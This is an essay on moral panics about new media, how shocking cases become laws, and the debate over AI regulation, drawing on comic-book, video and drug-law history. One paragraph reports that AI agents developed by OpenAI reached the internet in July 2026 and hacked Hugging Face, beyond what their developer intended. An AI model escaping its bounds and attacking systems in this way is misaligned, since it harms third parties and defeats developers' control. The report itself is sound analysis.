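# Moral panics about new media and what they predict for AI lawmaking

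## What a moral panic is and how a shocking case becomes a law

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm in which people treat a person, a group or a thing as a threat to society out of proportion to the harm it does. Sociologists began to use the term around 1970 for reactions to drug-taking and unruly youth, and later extended it to new media. Comic books alarmed parents and legislators in the 1950s, as did home video in the 1980s. Violent video games, the internet and encryption (the scrambling of data so that only the intended reader can recover it) followed from the 1990s on. Each alarm led to statutes or to codes that an industry wrote to avoid them, and often a single shocking case drove the alarm. In 2025 and 2026 legislators passed laws on AI chatbots, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

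Two lines of research address what kind of law follows when a new medium alarms the public and one case comes to stand for the danger. Sociologists have studied how alarm spreads, and political scientists and lawyers have studied why some alarms lead to a law and most do not.

### How an alarm unfolds

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the standard account in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides Cohen's definition into six steps. First, a condition, an episode, a person or a group emerges and people come to see it as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians defend society's morals. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities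 work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen did not think the sequence inevitable, and he noted that some panics leave only folklore while others change the law.

Cohen identifies four groups in a moral panic: the press, the police and politicians, the public, and "moral entrepreneurs", people or bodies that campaign for society to define something as a threat and control it. On Critcher's reading, the usual result is a change in the law or in how the authorities enforce it. After the panic over the Mods and Rockers, Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already in progress and brought in another on criminal damage. Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual response as an attempt to solve the problem.

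A town facing a real epidemic might pass through most of the same steps, so the sequence alone cannot separate a panic from a justified alarm. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda tried to draw that line in 1994 with five criteria:

- concern: a heightened level of worry, visible in polls, press coverage and lobbying;
- hostility: anger at a group that people come to regard as an enemy of respectable society;
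- consensus: at least minimal agreement, across society or a large part of it, that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportion: more concern than the objective harm would warrant;
- volatility: a sudden rise and an equally quick fall.

Consensus may have become rarer since Cohen wrote. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks that many would-be panics now turn into culture wars because the accused can answer with their own media and experts. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, counters that platforms on balance intensify alarm, since they favour content that provokes outrage and let ordinary users start a panic without editors or religious leaders. Both could be true, since a country can become more alarmed and less united at the same time.

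An alarm is a panic when it is out of proportion to the harm, and this criterion is the hardest to establish while the alarm is under way. An observer can count headlines in the first week, but cannot call them excessive without comparing them with the harm, which nobody has measured yet. Critcher recounts the American campaign over missing children, which gained force from the abduction and murder of a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year, and Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984. Journalists did not attack the credibility of the figures until 1985, after the laws had passed.

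Better statistics would not always settle whether a reaction is disproportionate. As Garland points out, alarmed people are usually reacting to a potential threat as well as to known conduct, and no one can count what has not happened yet. The dispute is also partly moral, because two people may agree on the number of incidents but disagree about how grave each one is. Some critics go further and call disproportion unmeasurable. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) points out that some of these critics contradict themselves, since they also defend the public's fear as a rational response to danger, which requires the same comparison of fear with danger. He suggests comparing the reactions to similar harms. In the 1980s, a supposed syndrome of "crack babies" drew enormous attention, while alcohol, which irrefutably harms the unborn, drew little.

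Goode also lists early warning signs: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that reporters present as typical, words such as "epidemic" and "plague", and bills that suspend constitutional guarantees. These are useful, but most of them measure how strongly people react, and people also use words like "plague" when the danger is real. False stories bear directly on harm, but it takes time to confirm that they are false. Goode's example is a 1967 paper in *Science* reporting that LSD damaged chromosomes; the detailed refutation came in 1971. Skeptics can also be wrong about a danger, and Garland cites the historian Philip Jenkins, who set out to debunk fears about child pornography online and concluded that the problem was real and neglected. Some critics object that the label "moral panic" is a way of dismissing other people's moral views without answering them.

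### When the threat is a new medium

Cohen's model needs some adjustment for comics or video, where the supposed menace is an object and there may be no villainous group. The media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted it with the concept of a media panic, a moral panic about a new medium or technology, usually because of its feared effect on the young. Critcher lists five features of a media panic in a chapter of Nicholas and O'Malley's *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*. First, the media start and carry the discussion. Second, the discussion is emotional and polarised, with the medium seen as either good or bad, and the negative view is usually more visible. Third, adults conduct it, chiefly about children. Fourth, those who press the case often have a professional stake, as librarians, critics or academics. Fifth, it develops like a story, with a beginning "often catapulted by single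 case", a peak at which the state or a profession intervenes, and an ending that seems to resolve the problem.

Drotner attributed these panics partly to tension between generations, because new media attract the young and threaten the cultural competence of their elders. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* lends this some support, reporting that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts youth.

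The psychologist Amy Orben asks why the same fears keep returning with so little learned in between. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Hardly anyone now worries about radio. Orben's cycle has four stages:

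1. Panic creation. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people link it to some social trouble that already worries them.
2. Political outsourcing. Politicians gain credit by taking up the cause, then hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. Wheel reinvention. Researchers lack a theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question (does it harm children?) and only slowly reach better ones, such as which children, which content and in what circumstances.
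4. No progress, new panic. The results come too late to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and the cycle restarts.

The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. Orben does not conclude that legislators should do nothing. She draws on the technology theorist David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has built itself around the technology and control has become slow and expensive. Legislators who wait for evidence may therefore act too late, while those who act early must do so without knowing what the effects will be. The cycle explains why evidence arrives late, but it is limited as a guide to new cases because the fears that look comical today are the ones that faded. It cannot show that the next fear is false, though *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some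 worries about AI may subside in the same way.

### From alarm to statute

Many alarms produce no law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) cites one explanation, the "policy monopolies" that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described in 1993. In a policy monopoly, a settled arrangement controls both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it, and little changes until that arrangement breaks down.

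*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises a more general account that the political scientist John Kingdon offered in 1984. Kingdon described three streams that mostly flow separately: problems competing for attention, solutions that experts and advocates have already worked out, and politics, meaning who governs, what interest groups want and what the national mood seems to be. When the streams bring together a problem, a ready solution and political will, a policy window opens, and for a short period a law can pass.

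The push for a law often comes from a focusing event, a sudden, striking event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland (2018) considers Kingdon's original concept too broad. Birkland's own 1997 definition covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or reveal possible harm, that concentrate the harm on a place or a community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. A child's death that a family links to a new medium can meet all of these criteria. Birkland nonetheless calls such events *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which will have an effect.

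Shocking events only sometimes lead to new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience rather than single events. They also caution that a new law does not prove that anyone learned anything, and that many such laws merely put more money into existing programmes.

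For laws that follow a shocking case, the stream of ready solutions matters most. Birkland observes that an event helps advocates of a particular policy argue for it more effectively. Because they had their policy before the event, the resulting law may fit the problem they were working on better than it fits the case that got it passed.

Windows explain when a law passes, but not why a legislature, or a whole country, comes to believe in a danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, the more people repeat a claim, the more easily examples come to mind and the truer the claim seems, so still more people repeat it. Two motives drive this process. In an informational cascade, people who know little adopt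 what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people voice the common view, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval. "Availability entrepreneurs" start cascades on purpose by fixing attention on a chosen case.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a disused canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press reported residents' fears. In 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency found contamination but judged it no threat. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests, and once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. State and federal authorities declared emergencies. In 1980 someone leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents before the agency could review it, and the *New York Times* put it on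 the front page. Scientists later discredited the study. People who urged caution risked fierce criticism. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents.

The agency was already drafting such a law when the story broke, which fits Kingdon's account, and the publicity got it passed. Kuran and Sunstein chose the case to make a point, and they admit in a footnote that a vivid example also works on their readers' availability heuristic. They also write that cascades often do good by forcing debate on problems that people have long ignored.

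### One death and an unknown rate

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a headset that tells teenagers stories at night, and two million teenagers in one country use it. A fifteen-year-old user dies by suicide, and the family finds a bleak story among the last recordings.

Suppose that 5 teenagers in 100,000 die by suicide in this country each year. If the headset makes no difference, about 100 of its 2,000,000 users will die this way in a year. If it raises the rate to 6, about 120 will die, and if it comforts lonely teenagers and lowers the rate to 4, about 80 will. A reporter who looks for a death will find one in all three cases, since even in the safest the chance of a year with none is about e<sup>−80</sup>, which is effectively zero. By Bayes' rule, evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is likelier under one than the other. A death is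 virtually certain under all three, so knowing that one user has died should not change a careful judge's estimate of the danger.

Nobody in the country does this calculation, because the company keeps its user count private and coroners do not record headset use. When parents are asked how dangerous the headset is, they think of the one case they know. Sunstein (2005) writes in *Precautions against What?* that availability can make some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude".

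In the second week reporters search for similar deaths and find three. The known toll has risen from one to four because people began to look, but it looks like a trend. A head teacher bans the headset on a hunch and nine others follow, so parents elsewhere assume that ten head teachers reached the same judgement independently. A psychologist who doubts the link turns down a television interview to avoid contradicting a grieving mother. The opposition asks why the government has done nothing. A children's charity already has a two-year-old draft bill requiring parental consent for any device with a microphone. The minister adopts it, and it passes within two months.

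A year later statisticians obtain the full count, but it may not settle much. With 100 deaths expected, chance alone typically moves the yearly figure by about 10 either way (the square root of 100), so a count of 120 is only suggestive. Some of the excess may also have arisen because lonely teenagers were more likely to buy the headset. The legislature would have passed the same bill in all three worlds, including the one in which the headset was preventing about 20 deaths a year.

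If the recordings showed that the headset had played messages encouraging the child to die, the case would prove that the product can do this. A regulator could then reasonably demand a repair, even without knowing how often it happens.

### Timeline

Petley's *Are We Insane?* dates the first national newspaper story in the home video panic to 12 May 1982, about two years before the British statute.

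| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1954 | Comic books: US Senate hearings; industry adopts the Comics Code |
| 1955 | Comic books: UK Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act |
| May 1982 | Home video: first national press story in Britain |
| 1984 | Home video: UK Video Recordings Act |
| 1993 | Video games: US Senate hearings |
| 1993 | Encryption: US government proposes the Clipper chip |
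| 1994 | Video games: US industry sets up a ratings board |
| 1994 | Home video: Parliament tightens the 1984 Act |
| 1996 | Internet: US Communications Decency Act |
| 1998 | Internet: US Child Online Protection Act and Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |
| 2005 | Video games: California restricts sales of violent games to minors |
| 2016 | Encryption: UK Investigatory Powers Act |
| 2018 | Encryption: Australian Assistance and Access Act |
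| May 2025 | Sexual deepfakes: US Take It Down Act |
| September 2025 | Frontier AI: California's SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Companion chatbots: California's SB 243 |
| December 2025 | Frontier AI: New York's RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 and SB 243 take effect |
| May 2026 | Platforms' removal duty under the Take It Down Act begins |

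## The argument that AI lawmaking repeats old mistakes

The legislature in the headset example would have passed its bill whatever the product did. Some lawyers and policy analysts think legislators usually make technology law this way, and advise them to hold back on regulating AI. They argue from history that alarms over new technologies have mostly come to nothing. They also make a stronger legal argument, that a statute aimed at a single technology tends to do damage even when the worry behind it is sound.

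### Fear as a form of argument

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Adam Thierer, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, treats alarm as a form of bad reasoning. He borrows a template from Douglas Walton's work on argumentation, in which a speaker describes a frightening situation, warns that it will happen to you if you do A, and concludes that you should not do A. Applied to violent video games, the argument is that playing them makes children violent, so children should not play them. Thierer raises four objections. Researchers dispute the link. Where violent play and violent acts do go together, a child's upbringing or mental state may explain both. Children react differently to the same images. And someone who accepts that some games harm some children can still prefer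 filters and conversation to a ban.

Thierer thinks weak arguments of this kind persuade people because of "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for elites stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. One of his examples is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that Congress established in 1984. It repeatedly put the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year but could produce no evidence for the figure. Thierer grants that the centre does vital work, but points out that its revenue grows with the threats it identifies. Companies have similar motives. During the scare over predators on social networks, some vendors of age-verification software pressed lawmakers to require it.

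Audiences also contribute to moral panics. In 1983 the journalism professor W. Phillips Davison proposed the "third-person effect", in which people expect a message to influence others more than themselves. Thierer cites later studies that found this pattern in attitudes to news, rap lyrics, television violence, video games and pornography, where people who wanted restrictions discounted the effect on themselves. This pattern and the finding in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* that familiarity weakens such beliefs both help to explain how people can become alarmed when there is little harm. Neither measures the harm, since someone who grew up with a technology may have learned that it is safe or may have stopped noticing what it does.

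Thierer concludes that legislators should reject the precautionary principle, under which the state restricts a technology until its makers can show it is safe. He prefers education, tools for parents, and the resilience people acquire by living with a technology and correcting mistakes as they appear.

### The panic cycle and the call to wait

A decade later, Grady and Castro, two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, applied similar reasoning to chatbots and image generators. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* describes a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. At first, few people know the technology and fear is low. Then advocates, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm, and politicians lend it authority. Fear fades as the public starts using the technology. Finally, everyone moves on, and the alarmists turn to a newer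 technology.

They illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and film. An American newspaper blamed dime novels for sending an 11-year-old to an asylum. In the 1920s the press blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, said in 1916 that films were responsible for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that on the whole the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

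In the spring of 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage of the cycle, before the peak. They objected to Italy's ban on ChatGPT that March and to late amendments that would have classed text generators as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. They advised legislators to "hit pause" on new rules aimed specifically at generative AI and to wait for the last stage of the cycle, and said that any law that proved necessary should then address actual harms.

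This is hard to use as a guide to timing. Like Cohen's sequence, the stages fit justified alarm as well as groundless alarm, so calling the present moment a "rising panic" assumes the alarm is groundless. The advice also comes close to ruling out legislation, because hardly anyone is asking for a law by the fourth stage.

### Why a sound worry can still make a bad law

The fullest legal case for restraint does not depend on the alarm being false. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in four steps that it is "the future that needs protection from the law".

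Dickinson starts with what legislators can know. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge needed for a good rule is scattered among millions of people, many of whom do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. He gives alcohol as a comparison, since experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful after at least a century of research. A legislature that bans deceptive political deepfakes must weigh the voters it protects against the satire it deters, and it has no means of doing so. Dickinson writes that "Error becomes law," because the legislature's guess binds everyone once it is enacted.

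The second step is that large companies help shape the rules, because they care more about a technical statute than any single voter does and have expertise that legislators lack. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators rushed through to forestall a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. They relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists. Small firms then found it harder than large ones to bear the cost of compliance. Dickinson also cites Mississippi's age-verification law for social media. Of two small rivals to the big platforms, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

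Third, statutes stay in place while technology changes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish people who broke into government and financial systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The act also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and on one reading an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal offence. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, by six votes to three.

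Finally, Dickinson argues that general law already covers most of the harms AI might cause. Defamation requires a false, damaging statement published with at least negligence, but it has never required a human author, so a company can be liable for what its chatbot writes about a real person. Product liability covers a badly designed self-driving car. When nobody can find the fault inside a neural network, courts can apply *res ipsa loquitur*, which infers carelessness from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it. They could also impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The federal ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices covers websites that trick people into subscriptions. He says courts should work these questions out case by case, and innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm.

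The point about incumbents is serious for anyone drafting an AI bill, because a costly duty can drive out small firms and leave large ones in place. The rest of the argument has gaps. The 1986 act is an awkward example because it started narrow and did its damage after Congress broadened it. Dickinson favours broad standards for courts to interpret, but the courts took decades to settle what a few of the act's vague words meant. By his own account, the privacy act also meaningfully expanded users' rights.

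Ignorance is not a reason for inaction either, because a legislature that cannot foresee the effect of a rule cannot foresee the effect of having none. Collingridge's point about the difficulty of acting late also still applies. Lawsuits after the event work only if victims can sue and the defendant can pay. Those conditions usually hold for libel, car crashes and deceptive web pages, but a company could not pay for a disaster that cost more than it was worth. Many people who want laws on frontier AI worry about disasters on that scale.

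### From whether to legislate to how

By August 2026, part of the restraint camp had changed its position. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes much of what legislators have proposed for chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF complains that legislators are "recycling this playbook" from social media, with age checks for everyone and outright bans for minors. It counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. It objects that a vague duty to prevent "harm" would lead companies to block useful material on suicide or eating disorders, and notes that one federal bill on AI companions had a definition broad enough to cover Apple's Siri.

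Yet ITIF also writes that recent events, including child suicides and violent shootings, "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". It recommends a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Apps and websites would then have to block age-restricted content on that device. ITIF also supports crisis-referral rules like California's.

Three years earlier, Grady and Castro had read a similar case differently. When the *Brussels Times* reported that a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, they called the implied causal link dangerous and compared it to Victorian claims about novels. They were right that one death is not evidence of how often such deaths occur. But unlike a novel, a chatbot composes its replies to the person typing, and its logs can show what it told them, so the comparison was no reason to skip examining those logs. ITIF did not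 wait for the fourth stage of the cycle, and much of its advice is about how to draft laws.

### The panic turned upside down

Some critics of the AI industry also describe the alarm as a moral panic, but they blame the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, call it an inverted panic. Cohen's moral entrepreneurs condemned outsiders, but in their account the main people warning of catastrophe are executives, chief scientists and investors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they are warning about their own product. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful, so "alarmism functions as sophisticated marketing hype". It also helps the companies ask for capital, subsidised energy infrastructure and looser environmental oversight to stay ahead of China. Licensing and rules that apply above a threshold of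 computing power may then keep smaller and open-source developers out.

Thierer noted in 2013 that companies profit from fear, but the companies he described mostly promoted fear of someone else. Google and others in Silicon Valley encouraged governments to worry about Microsoft's market power, and Microsoft later did the same about Google.

A second part of the inverted argument concerns the word "AI", which covers chatbots, small medical classifiers and machines that do not exist. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human thought, while the EU stresses autonomy. Luccioni and LaCroix think that laws meant to govern "AI" as a whole are bound to fail, and that talk of a single autonomous agent hides the people and companies who make the decisions. Their objection resembles ITIF's complaint about the word "chatbot".

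Both camps suspect that heavy compliance regimes suit the largest firms, and both think existing law reaches further than the public debate suggests. But Dickinson worries most that the state will act too early, and wants legislators to stand back while courts deal with injuries as they arise. Luccioni and LaCroix worry most that the industry will escape the obligations other businesses bear. They want stronger enforcement of consumer-protection, antitrust and worker-protection law, together with new laws on specific uses. They point to measures against discrimination in automated hiring and against models that generate child sexual abuse material. They also cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which its parties amended using regular scientific reviews, as evidence that rules can keep up with changing knowledge.

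The inverted argument also has weak points. A warning can be true even if a company gains from it, just as a danger can be real even if the advocates who describe it need donations. The warnings also come from outside the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention eminent researchers who fear for human survival and open letters with thousands of signatures. They also say that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, such as the strain that data centres put on power and water. But they report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data-centre construction, and that the issue was among the most bipartisan in the 2026 midterm elections.

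In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that people described this corporate security failure as the quirk of a rogue machine. Their objection is partly convincing. OpenAI should certainly answer for the hack as any company would, but its agents also went where it had not meant them to go, which makes it harder to dismiss fears about losing control of AI as pure speculation.

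### What a list of false alarms can prove

Suppose that new technologies set off forty public alarms in a century. Whether thirty of them were groundless or only ten, an author could find four absurd examples, just as the reporter in the headset story could find a death whatever effect the product had. To learn how often such alarms are false, someone would have to count the justified ones too. Grady and Castro chose three media that the public came to love, so their cycle was bound to end in acceptance.

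Dickinson's history has the same difficulty, most clearly in its chapter on elevators. Some early laws were silly. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Yet by his own account, early hoists were dangerous and frayed ropes often caused accidents. Some statutes of the period called for safety clutches and automatic doors. He mentions the elevator's long safety record without asking how much of it such rules produced. When people deal with a danger, later generations may conclude that there was never much to fear.

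The cycle makes one testable prediction, that fear should fall as people use the technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, according to Grady and Castro. More than three years later, Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests in India, Britain and France, and students who boo any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies. Those students are among the youngest adults, so older people's nostalgia doesn't explain their reaction well. But fear of novels took decades to fade, so three years is a short time to test the prediction.

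Writers who urge restraint often explain alarm by pointing to who funds it. Grady and Castro observe that a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that superhuman AI will end humanity, received nearly $15 million from the funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. They do not name the backers of their own institute. Thierer quotes the sociologist Karen Sternheimer, who says that research almost always has an ideological basis, whether in the researchers or in the groups that fund them. Her point applies equally to policy institutes whose advice would spare an industry new rules.

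## The argument that shocking cases expose real harm

Defenders of laws made after scandals note that a history of false alarms leaves out the alarms that were right. They object that the term "moral panic" lets people dismiss a danger without measuring it. They can also cite drug regulation, where two disasters led to rules that American manufacturers still follow.

### A label that can assume its conclusion

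Garland observes that analysts of moral panics assume the reaction is out of proportion to the threat, which is what they need to prove. He connects this habit to the young sociologists who developed the idea in the 1960s. They were often closer in outlook to drug-takers than to the police, and Garland paraphrases their message to respectable society as "Relax, don't panic, no one here is getting hurt". That was a fair response to scuffles between Mods and Rockers. But in 1978 Stuart Hall and colleagues applied the term to British alarm about mugging, a crime that does hurt people. The criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their reading of the robbery statistics and their view of how people ought to respond to violence. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use "moral panic" in print, later helped found a school of criminology with the motto "take crime seriously".

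Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS, made a more radical objection. He argued that a sociologist who finds a reaction excessive is comparing it only with the sociologist's own picture of the world, so the dispute is over whose picture prevails. Garland does not go that far. He thinks researchers can measure conduct, damage and even risk with reasonable objectivity, though moral judgements will still differ. On his view, "moral panic" can be an accurate description, but only after someone has measured these things.

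Analysts are also selective about where they apply the term. The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had all five features on Goode and Ben-Yehuda's list, but when a journalist interviewed several experts on moral panics six months later, Goode among them, all carefully avoided calling it one. Garland thinks they were partly unsure how great the danger was, but mainly unwilling to debunk people's fears amid so much grief. He also finds very few studies that apply the term to a worry the researcher shares. David, Rohloff and colleagues write in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that most researchers in the field are critical, interpretive and qualitative. Published studies of moral panics therefore have the same weakness as Grady and Castro's list of silly fears about jazz and film, because both mostly cover alarms that the writers already doubted.

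People can also underreact to real harm. Cohen later wrote a book about this error, which he called denial, and distinguished three forms of it: claiming that nothing happened, that what happened isn't what you think, or that it was not really bad. Garland notes that sociologists have terms for reacting too much and too little, but none for reacting appropriately. He uses child abuse to show why that matters. The British scare over satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s seems to have had no basis, while ordinary neglect and violence against children were real and common. He argues that an exaggerated outcry can force a real problem onto the agenda, and that the facts may then be enough to explain the laws that follow.

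### The elixir of 1937

In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that had been saving lives as a tablet and a powder. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September the firm began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required a test.

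On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles. They recovered all of the 240 gallons except about six, which patients had drunk. The drug killed 105 people, including 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

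The elixir's known death toll also rose because people went looking for cases. A druggist in Georgia told an inspector that his only customer for the elixir was well, but local gossip led the inspector to two more buyers, both dead. A South Carolina doctor said that none of the five people he had given it to had died, but four of them had. In the headset example, a similar search turned up suicides that would have happened anyway, whereas the elixir's victims shared an unusual illness. Their kidneys failed, they stopped passing urine, and they were ill for one to three weeks after taking a product that had been on sale for only a few weeks. Such a cluster would have been practically impossible if the elixir had been harmless, so the first nine deaths an inspector confirmed were already strong evidence that it was dangerous.

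The FDA could seize the stock only for misbranding, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. Had the company called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal power to recover it. The owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, regretted the deaths but saw no "responsibility on our part", since the firm had made no error in manufacture and could not have foreseen the result. But a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, said the elixir was part of a pattern. He listed deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen, and poisonings from radium preparations, none of which had been enough to change the law.

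### How much of the 1938 Act the deaths explain

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, and the usual explanation is the elixir. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) studies the Act and describes this kind of explanation as a "commonplace assertion" about regulation in general. In this explanation, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond. The competing capture theory holds that industries seek regulation for their own advantage.

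Some historians explain the 1938 Act as a response to tragedy. In *History of Food and Drug Regulation in the United States*, Marc Law (2004) writes that makers of patent medicines and their allies in Congress held off reform until public outcry over the deaths broke the deadlock. David Cavers gives a more complicated account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft the first bill in 1933, and he admits he is a biased judge.

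Cavers doubts that there was much of an outcry about the bill. Newspapers and radio stations carried the warnings about the elixir, but the legislation never attracted wide attention. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blames publishers who feared for their advertising revenue. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

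Congress had already made some progress before the deaths. The Senate passed a version of the bill in March 1937, six months before the first bottles went out, and Cavers thinks there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would follow. The industry wanted to weaken the bill, and it kept trying after the deaths. In March 1938 supporters of the FDA lost their fight to give the agency control of drug advertising, which went to the Federal Trade Commission. Apple growers, who resented federal limits on lead arsenate residue on their fruit, then persuaded a House committee to let any of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, wrote that keeping the old law would be better. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision in June, days before the Act passed.

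The deaths changed what the Act contained. None of the earlier bills required drugs to be approved before sale, and Cavers concedes that the disaster might have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. In late 1937 Senator Royal Copeland, a physician who had sponsored the reform from the start, introduced a separate bill to keep a new drug off the market unless experts generally recognised it as safe or the government had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate, and the House added a fuller version to the main Act. The agriculture secretary's report to Congress helped to make the case. It presented the deaths as avoidable and included a bereaved mother's letter and a photograph, according to *Drugs that will take little lives*, a history from the British medical defence body MDDUS.

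Most of the Act therefore came from five years of drafting, but its most important clause came from the elixir case, which probably also made the House act faster. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this clause turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that evaluates new ones. Birkland warns that a law may fit its advocates' older problem better than the case that got it passed. This applies to much of the Act, but not to the clause on new drugs, because its drafters knew exactly what had gone wrong.

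The clause also goes against the advice of people who urge restraint, because it puts into law the precautionary principle that Thierer wants legislators to reject. Dickinson prefers lawsuits after an injury, but that remedy would have been available to the families only after their relatives had died.

### Thalidomide and the price of caution

Thalidomide, a sedative marketed for morning sickness, caused deformities in thousands of babies in Europe around 1960. The FDA had not approved it in the United States because an examiner, Frances Kelsey, held it up. As Marc Law points out, Kelsey was worried about nerve damage and did not know about the birth defects, which researchers in Europe discovered. Still, the 1938 clause gave her the power to wait for better evidence.

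Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA more control over clinical trials, manufacturing and prescription drug advertising. The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the disaster, because thalidomide was dangerous and existing law already covered danger. Ballentine notes that the bill was pending before the news broke, which makes 1962 a better example than 1938 of an event helping an older proposal become law.

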